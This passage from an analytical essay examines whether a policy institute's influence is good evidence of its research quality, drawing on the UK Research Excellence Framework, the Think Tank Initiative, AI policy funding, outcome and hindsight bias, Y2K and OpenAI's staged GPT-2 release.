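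If quality and reach vary equally, an institute 2 units above average in influence has an expected quality 1 unit above average. If institutes then compete for funds and only some can afford lobbyists and press officers, reach will vary more. Should its variance rise to four times that of quality, the expected quality of an institute with the same influence would be only 0.4 units above average. Influence becomes a worse guide to quality here because some institutes gain more reach than others. If they all gained the same amount, it would be as good a guide as before.

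So far nobody's research has become worse. But suppose institutes also move staff from research to promotion, so that average quality falls by 0.5 and average reach rises by 1. Average influence then rises by 0.5, and institutes across the field report growing success in their annual reports. An institute whose influence is 2 units above the new average now has an expected quality 0.1 units below the old average (0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1). A funder still using the original formula would see that its influence was 2.5 units above the old average and infer that its quality was 1.25 units above the old average.

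Even then, influence gives some information about quality. The most influential tenth of institutes would average about 0.3 units above the field's old average quality, while the field as a whole would average 0.5 below it. Before the competition began, the most influential tenth would have averaged 1.2 units above it.

This reassurance depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing hard for a measure depends on how often the measure differs enormously from the goal. If such differences are rare but not negligible (a "long tail"), optimizing harder can stop helping the goal or even harm it.

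Political reach plausibly has a long tail. Suppose that, in the version with equal variances, one institute in a hundred also has a close friend in the cabinet, worth 10 extra units of reach. An institute with an influence of 4 probably has no such friend, and its expected quality is 2. An institute with an influence of 10 almost certainly does, and its expected quality is only average. A funder that gave all its money to the most influential institute would therefore be rewarding a political connection rather than better research.

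### The Research Excellence Framework

Since 2014, British universities have competed on influence through the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of their research that helps determine who gets about £2 billion of public money a year, according to REF 2029 (2026). The weight of impact beyond academia rose from 20% to 25% in 2021, according to NCCPE's *Research Excellence Framework*. The next round, REF 2029, will keep impact at 25%, with 55% for contributions to knowledge and 20% for strategy, people and research environment.

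Universities describe their impact in case studies, which expert panels grade. A unit with 50 staff submits four, and it chooses its strongest examples rather than typical ones. The guidance in REF 2029 (2025) requires the university to show that the impact would not have occurred, or would have been significantly smaller, without its research. A case study that fails this test gets no grade. The test is stricter than contribution analysis, which can credit a report even if another would have served as well. The university must also name outside sources who can corroborate its claims.

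The incentives are large. LSE's *What is the value of four star REF outputs* (2024) estimates that a case study with the top grade brings in about £880,000 over a funding cycle in medicine, science and engineering, and about £480,000 in the social sciences, arts and humanities, if total funding stays the same. Universities spent £141 million preparing their impact statements for 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities spent average £3 million each on 2021 REF*. That is about £22,000 per case study. The impact part of the 2014 exercise cost £55 million (Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* (2015)), but the method of estimating costs has since changed.

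Exaggeration is the best-documented response. Hyland and Jiang (2025), in *Hype and the manufacture of impact in REF submissions*, examined 6,361 case studies from 2021 and found promotional language throughout, significantly more than in typical academic writing. Pure-knowledge fields used the most, perhaps because their impact is hardest to show. Hyland and Jiang had earlier searched 800 case studies from 2014 for 400 promotional terms (Social Science Space, 2023) and found 2.11 per 100 words, compared with 1.55 in research articles (The Publication Plan, *Hype in research*, 2023).

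Comparing case studies with research articles overstates the effect of funding. A case study is written to argue that some work mattered, so it would probably contain more praise than an article even if no funding depended on it. A better comparison would be with descriptions of impact that academics wrote before the REF began rewarding them in 2014.

Style may also affect the grades. Researchers quoted by Bournemouth University found that high-scoring case studies differed from low-scoring ones in language as well as content, and expressed less uncertainty than academic writing usually does. Fast Track Impact's *Using narratives for research impact assessment is less problematic* defends case studies, arguing that they capture more than any available indicator. Fast Track Impact sells training to academics, so it has an interest in the system, but the defence is plausible. A case study may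 be both confident and highly graded because its evidence is strong, so the grades alone can't show whether style had an effect.

Defenders can also point to UKRI's *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 impact case studies*, which reports that the research behind the case studies is cited well above the world average. This is weaker support than it seems, because universities chose the examples and the rules required the research to reach at least two stars on a four-star quality scale. REF 2029 will drop that minimum. Its organisers say that weaker research can also have excellent impact, and that the rule was burdensome and kept out valuable local work. These are good reasons if the aim is to reward impact, but without the minimum, a high impact grade will be worse evidence of good research.

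The evidence shows that universities exaggerate their influence, but it doesn't show that they do worse research to gain it. A department that neglected quality to pursue impact would risk the 55% of its grade that depends on contributions to knowledge. Many academics seem to accept this system. In a survey, the vast majority of respondents thought the benefits of the 2021 exercise outweighed its costs, which came to 3–4% of the money distributed, compared with about 12% for project grants (UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published*). Universities were less enthusiastic about its value for money, which 21% rated good, 58% moderate and 21% low, according to Times Higher Education.

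### The Think Tank Initiative

The Think Tank Initiative was also meant to produce influence, but paid for it much less directly. In the ten years to 2019, several governments and foundations, including the Hewlett and Gates foundations, spent well over 200 million Canadian dollars through it on 43 think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of the support was core funding, which a think tank can spend as it chooses rather than on a particular project.

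*External Evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative (TTI)* (Christoplos, Pain and colleagues, 2019) concluded that core funding had achieved more than any other part of the programme. The think tanks that changed most had used it to hire a critical mass of researchers and to broaden and improve their work. Training courses and other add-ons had mixed results.

Communications improved at almost all the think tanks, while research quality improved more slowly and less evenly. The evaluators had no doubts about quality at the think tanks that grew most, but they did have doubts about some of those that had only consolidated or survived. Funding may therefore increase reach more reliably than quality, even when the funder asks for both. The programme deliberately paid for better communications, so the think tanks were not gaming it by improving them.

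Christoplos and colleagues also concluded that a think tank's identity and political position can matter more than what it says, however good its research. In terms of the model, reach varied a great deal. The think tanks concentrated on the aspects of quality that they expected to bring influence, which does harm only if they neglect flaws that ministers wouldn't notice.

Nobody knows how these think tanks would have done without the money. In *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact*, Taylor (2022), the programme's former manager, recalls that the funders considered a comparison with unsuccessful applicants but decided it was unrealistic. They also chose not to focus on whether people's lives improved, because they doubted that evaluators could answer that question. Some think tank directors feared losing later grants if judgements of their performance were published. The programme also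 collected "stories of change" about its grantees' influence. Taylor valued these as both evidence and publicity, but their use as publicity gave the writers a reason to leave out failures.

### Who pays for AI policy research

Much of the money for independent AI policy research comes from a few philanthropic funders, such as those behind GovAI.

These funders say they judge work by criteria other than how many proposals are adopted. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it would support work that had more than a 90% chance of failure if the potential benefits were large enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several advisers to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, then combines their estimates with an algorithm. When Longview launched a public fund in 2022, it looked for projects with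 a case that most interested donors would understand.

These methods could still reward visible influence indirectly. If a few great successes have to make up for many failures, the funder needs to know whether the successes did any good, but the extremal effect is most likely to mislead it in those cases. Donors who aren't specialists will also find it easier to understand that a government adopted a proposal than to understand why the argument for it is sound.

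There is little public evidence on whether AI policy institutes have changed their research in response. Institutes describe their influence in the same annual reports that thank their donors. This suggests that they think donors care about influence, but not that anyone changed a conclusion to gain it. An investigator could look for such changes by comparing an institute's conclusions before and after its main funder took a public position, or by comparing institutes that depend on grants with university centres with their own endowments.

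### The case for more advocacy

Some advocates complain of the opposite, that funders have paid for too little influence. One of them counted 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count covers people whose websites or LinkedIn profiles listed work on AI governance, and excludes government employees and most professors.

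The argument is that research does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are, just as a surveyor is worth hiring for a crew of a thousand builders but not for a crew of two. Most AI governance papers don't discuss a particular law, so their ideas have to go through policy analysts and drafters before they reach anyone who votes on laws. If the argument is right, the field produces more good ideas than it can present to decision makers and should move many researchers into advocacy.

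The advocate has an interest in this conclusion, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the advocate's organisation. The list of names is also private, so outsiders can't check it. But the imbalance is too large for small errors to explain. Even if every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional, there would still be 2.8 researchers for every advocate.

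Whether that ratio is wrong depends on how the two kinds of work combine. One simple possibility is

effect = (number of advocates)^a × (number of researchers)^b

With a fixed number of people, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is then b/a. A ratio of 3.6 is right only if 1% more research adds 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocacy. That would be hard to defend if the field already had good proposals and only needed to persuade people to adopt them. Opponents of regulation do spend money promoting their own proposals. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

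However, the formula assumes that the advocates promote good policies, and Muehlhauser's doubts about the field's goals apply here too. Advocates reply that the central problem is already clear, since AI developers have an incentive to release dangerous systems and more knowledge won't change it. A legislator who accepts this needs less research on whether to act, but still has to choose a threshold, an exemption and a penalty. The 10^26 threshold spread through several American measures before anyone had justified it, which suggests that persuasion was not the bottleneck in this case.

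Whether more advocacy makes influence a worse guide to quality depends on whose proposals it promotes. If only the best-connected institutes can afford advocates, reach becomes more uneven. But a funder could pay for advocates to promote any institute's proposals that independent reviewers find sound. In the model, if the variance of reach fell from four times that of quality back to the same level, the expected quality of an institute with influence 2 units above average would rise from 0.4 to 1. For now, if the count is roughly right, many sound proposals have never been considered by policymakers, and their lack of uptake is even weaker evidence against them.

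### How funders could reduce the pressure

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt advise funders to evaluate advocates instead of individual campaigns. Most campaigns fail, often for reasons that nobody involved could control, so a single win or loss is weak evidence of skill. They recommend judging an organisation by how well it adapts its strategy over many campaigns and by its reputation among people who work in the same area.

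A longer record reduces the effect of luck. Suppose that in the model three of the four units of variance in reach come from luck, which changes with every campaign, and one comes from lasting contacts. An institute whose influence is 2 units above average after one campaign has an expected quality 0.4 above average. If it keeps up the same average over ten campaigns, the estimate rises to about 0.9. But it can never exceed 1, however long the record, because averaging over campaigns doesn't remove the effect of contacts. Few AI policy organisations are old enough to have run ten campaigns. And Teles and Schmitt's method is designed to find effective advocates, who are valuable only if somebody else has checked the ideas they promote.

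Core funding also reduces the pressure, because an institute with five years of secure income can publish an unwelcome finding without losing next year's salaries. It also lets researchers work on questions that no ministry has asked yet. But the funder eventually has to decide which grants to renew, and if it decides by influence, the pressure returns, though less often. When the Think Tank Initiative ended, some of its grantees went back to relying on consultancy, which gives clients more say over what they study.

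Funders can also pay people to look for mistakes. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to check influential scientific papers, with larger bonuses for more serious errors. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. Such a prize tests the funder's beliefs, which is useful in a field where a few funders' beliefs affect so many institutes.

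Paying researchers to retract their own mistakes is riskier. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A bounty for retractions could likewise reward careless publishing. Funders could more safely pay outsiders for the errors they find and promise authors that an honest correction won't count against their next grant.

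Manheim (2018) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable with any metric. Specialists who review research can also be flattered or fooled, but random selection would make this harder. Each year, a funder could pick two of an institute's reports at random, whether or not a government had used them, and pay specialists to judge the reasoning without telling them which had been used. The institute couldn't put extra work into a few reports chosen for assessment, as universities do for the REF. At £5,000 a review, the checks would cost less than half as much as preparing one REF case study. The specialists would sometimes be wrong, but an institute's friends in government would no longer improve its score.

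## Judging an adopted idea by how things turned out

Specialists assessing a report will know what has happened in the world since it came out, even if they don't know whether a government used it. This makes it hard to judge fairly what its author should have thought beforehand. They may think worse of the advice because things turned out badly (outcome bias), or believe the outcome was easier to foresee than it was (hindsight bias).

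### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose heart surgery for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had shown the bias too.

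The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than was in the description. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. When a man turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30.

Another of their experiments resembles a funder's choice of whether to trust an adviser again. Students imagined that a classmate was picking decks of cards for both of them, and that each red card won them $20. In one version the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the first deck was poor, but not after a red one, so the classmate who lost the first draw had reasoned better than the one who won it. The students still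 preferred the classmate who won. Of the 29 whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Hindsight bias makes an event seem likelier once people know it happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a short passage about Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it likelier than students who weren't told the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he asked other students to answer as if they didn't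 know the outcome, the difference was still 9.2 points.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Similarly, someone who knows there was no missile gap may think the absence of Soviet launch sites was stronger evidence than it seemed in 1960.

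Outcome bias has replicated well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the heart surgery case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most thought outcomes should count, so some may have been rating the result rather than the thinking behind the decision. But the 44 who thought outcomes should not count also showed the bias.

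Replications of Fischhoff's experiment are less consistent. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many other settings. The bias is therefore probably real, but its size in short passages about unfamiliar events is uncertain.

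### A precaution that usually looks wasted

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 30 that has a 10% chance of occurring. The expected saving is 3, so the precaution is worth taking. But nine times out of ten the loss would not have occurred anyway, and the money looks wasted.

Either bias could lead a reviewer to criticise the adviser who recommended it. With hindsight bias, he might decide that the chance had obviously been only 2%, which would make the expected saving 0.6, less than the cost. With outcome bias, he might accept that the chance was 10% and still mark the adviser down because the 1 spent saved nothing.

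A long record can correct this. Suppose the adviser recommends 100 such precautions against unrelated dangers. If each danger has a 10% chance of arising, about ten will arise, and the precautions will save 300 at a cost of 100. If the true chance is 2%, about two will arise, and the precautions will save only 60. The chance that at least six dangers arise is 94% in the first case and less than 2% in the second, so a reviewer could almost certainly tell from the record which estimate was right. A record of ten precautions would be much less informative, because even if the adviser was right, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten dangers would arise.

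An adviser's record should also include the precautions she advised against, because someone who recommends every precaution will prevent some disasters without showing any judgement. Judging the record also requires knowing which dangers arose. This is easy with a flood barrier, because the river rises whether or not the barrier holds it back, but much harder with a precaution that stops the danger from appearing at all.

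AI strategy researchers seldom have even ten ideas adopted, and many of those ideas concern the same few dangers. Researchers can build a record faster with forecasts, since they can make dozens a year without persuading any government to act.

### The year 2000 problem

Only adopted ideas produce outcomes. If no government tries a proposed licensing scheme for AI models, nobody sees it fail, and its supporters can keep believing it would have worked. When a government does try a scheme, people blame it for the delays and loopholes that follow. Comparisons therefore favour the untried scheme, because people compare its imagined results with the real results of the one that was adopted.

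A precaution that succeeds can also look unnecessary afterwards, as the year 2000 problem shows. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent the late 1990s finding and fixing the affected programs. The Commerce Department estimated that this cost the United States alone about $100 billion. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax or an exaggeration.

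A quiet New Year was likely whether the Y2K repairs had worked or had never been necessary, so by itself it was hardly evidence for either view. Nobody could observe what would have happened without the repairs, and the nearest substitute was to compare countries. Italy and Russia had done much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. This counts against the most alarming forecasts, but less than it seems to, because such countries often depended less on old custom-built software and could install corrected versions of commercial programs that others had paid to fix.

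Tests before the deadline gave better evidence. Engineers set the clocks of test machines forward and watched some programs fail, which showed that particular repairs were necessary whatever happened later. Some errors also got through, including one in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages and more than 150 pregnant women were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

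The outcome also gives little reason to doubt the advice to repair the systems that had failed in tests. It is stronger evidence against the advice to check every minor device, since the countries that skipped much of this work had few problems. Someone who asks only whether the warnings were right will miss this difference.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, propagandists and hostile states might use AI. It urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing and to explore alternatives to full openness, such as sharing some work only with selected groups. Clark was then OpenAI's policy director, and Brundage joined the company later that year.

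A year later OpenAI adopted a version of this advice. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, because of "malicious applications." It would release a much smaller version instead, and it called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to the company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the staged release was meant to leave time between versions to study their risks and benefits.

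Some of the same people worked on both the research and the decision, which is unusually good evidence that the research influenced the decision. But it also means OpenAI was partly following its own staff, so the adoption is weak evidence that the advice was sound.

OpenAI had some evidence for its concern in February 2019. GPT-2 had set records on seven of the eight tasks it was tested on, and its abilities rose steadily with size, which suggested that much better models would follow. The company warned that people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It had studied synthetic news but had done no experiment on impersonation, as Clark (2024) acknowledged in *Import AI 375*.

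Many people immediately disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic language researchers were largely negative, with some claiming that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up, whether or not withholding the model was correct. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* supported the decision, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models.

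By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had also learned that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, however. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers found text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the version released in August (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. By then others had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give researchers a complete example of a staged release.

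The lack of misuse by November was weak evidence about the decision. GPT-2 may have been harmless, the delay may have prevented some harm, or nine months may have been too short for misuse to appear. But OpenAI then removed the precaution, so people could see what happened without it. Clark wrote five years later that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had occurred, though mostly with far better models, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use had been low-grade text generated to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. GPT-2 itself therefore seems to have been much less dangerous than OpenAI feared.

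This doesn't prove that the decision was wrong in February 2019. A better reason to think it was wrong is that others could copy the model. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, GPT-2 had a 10% chance of causing a loss of 30, and that delaying its release meant a loss of 1. If the delay would have prevented the whole loss of 30, it reduced the expected loss by 3. If it would have prevented only a fifth because rivals made copies, it reduced the expected loss by 0.6, which is less than the loss from delaying. OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-2, so critics could raise this objection without knowing how things would turn out. In August 2019 MIT Technology Review quoted the engineer Chip Huyen making it. Clark suspects that the staged release led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

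Huyen also thought the release might do some good by setting a precedent for later projects. This argument holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, because a company that expects to build dangerous models has reason to practise on a safer one. Some groups followed the precedent. The Allen Institute for AI used a staged release for its model Grover, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned whether OpenAI's "fanfare was warranted". *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the term has since become vaguer. Its author had seen only one analysis of the practice.

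Clark concludes more broadly that people who understand a technology may foresee what will happen but are poor at predicting when it will happen and how severe it will be. He roughly estimates that training a model like GPT-2 became more than a hundred times cheaper in five years, so even a successful attempt to restrict such models could not have lasted. His account is more credible because he is criticising a decision he took part in, but he also uses the lesson to argue against requiring licences to develop AI, which is a convenient conclusion for a co-founder of Anthropic. He still supports another proposal from the GPT-2 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do, because he thinks this would be useful however quickly AI develops.

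### When an outcome should change a judgement

Clark learned something from how GPT-2 turned out, and ignoring outcomes altogether would be foolish. Part of hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned the true values of some objects remembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they were, but also made more accurate estimates for new objects.

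Baron and Hershey accept two reasons for considering outcomes. A reviewer may not know what the decision maker knew, so a bad outcome can be evidence that she ignored a warning. An outcome can also improve estimates for similar future decisions, as drawing a card reveals something about an unfamiliar deck.

The likelihood ratio applies to outcomes as it does to adoption. Suppose the adviser in the earlier example puts the danger at 10% a year, a critic puts it at 2%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the danger arises in the first year, the observer should become 83% confident in the adviser's estimate. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to 48%. A disaster can therefore be strong evidence for someone who warned of it, even though one quiet year is almost no evidence against her. Twenty quiet years would lower the observer's confidence to about 15%,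 provided the precaution didn't keep the danger from showing.

An outcome can also help people notice a mistake in the original reasoning. Clark now thinks OpenAI imagined misuse by groups as skilled and well funded as itself, when few such groups exist and most misuse depended on simple chat interfaces that came later. If he is right, a reader of the 2019 announcement could have raised the same objection that week, so it counts against the soundness of OpenAI's reasoning.

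### A dated review

Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to work. It made little difference in Fischhoff's experiments, and he reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. He thinks helping reviewers reconstruct what people believed at the time might do more. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reanalysing a decision from the position of the person who made it. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew their attention to the decision maker's intentions.

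In a dated review, the reviewer collects only evidence that was available by the day of the decision. She writes down what the idea implied would happen, including any dates and probabilities its authors gave, and lists the alternatives people could have chosen. She then judges the reasoning and records her verdict before looking at the results.

For the GPT-2 decision, part of the review might look like this:

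| | Available on 14 February 2019 | Added after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A list of possible misuses, without probabilities | They mostly came later, with better models |
| Copying | A published paper describing the model | More than five groups had replicated it by August |
| Value of waiting | A plan to learn from an experiment in disclosure | Studies of credibility, extremist propaganda and detection |
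| Alternatives | Release everything, release nothing, or share the model with selected researchers | Nobody can observe their results |

The reviewer has to be careful to use only what people could have known in February 2019. Clark cites an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train, which would strengthen the objection about copying, but the reviewer should leave it out unless somebody could have made a similar estimate at the time. She should also leave out the estimate in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) that training such a model in 2024 cost around $20.

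An evaluator should compare the results with the forecasts she wrote down before seeing them. She should change her verdict on the reasoning only if the results reveal a fault that somebody could have found at the time, but she can be much freer in revising her view of whether the idea was correct. On this evidence, OpenAI was right that people would misuse language models and wrong about how soon it would matter. Its forecast was flawed from the start because it gave no probabilities, so readers could not tell how much delay the danger justified.

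A reviewer of a famous decision already knows how it turned out, and may pick the documents that fit that outcome. For a less famous report, one person could assemble the evidence and another, who doesn't know what happened, could judge it. Recording the evidence when a government or company adopts the idea would be better still. A funder could ask researchers for a page stating what they expect to happen with and without the policy, by when, and what would change their minds. In 2025, California's legislators could have asked for such a page about the 10^26 threshold, including a forecast of how many of the most capable models would fall below it.

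The same review works for ideas that nobody adopted, since judging the reasoning doesn't require an outcome. An ignored report would then no longer have an advantage just because its ideas were never tried and so couldn't fail.
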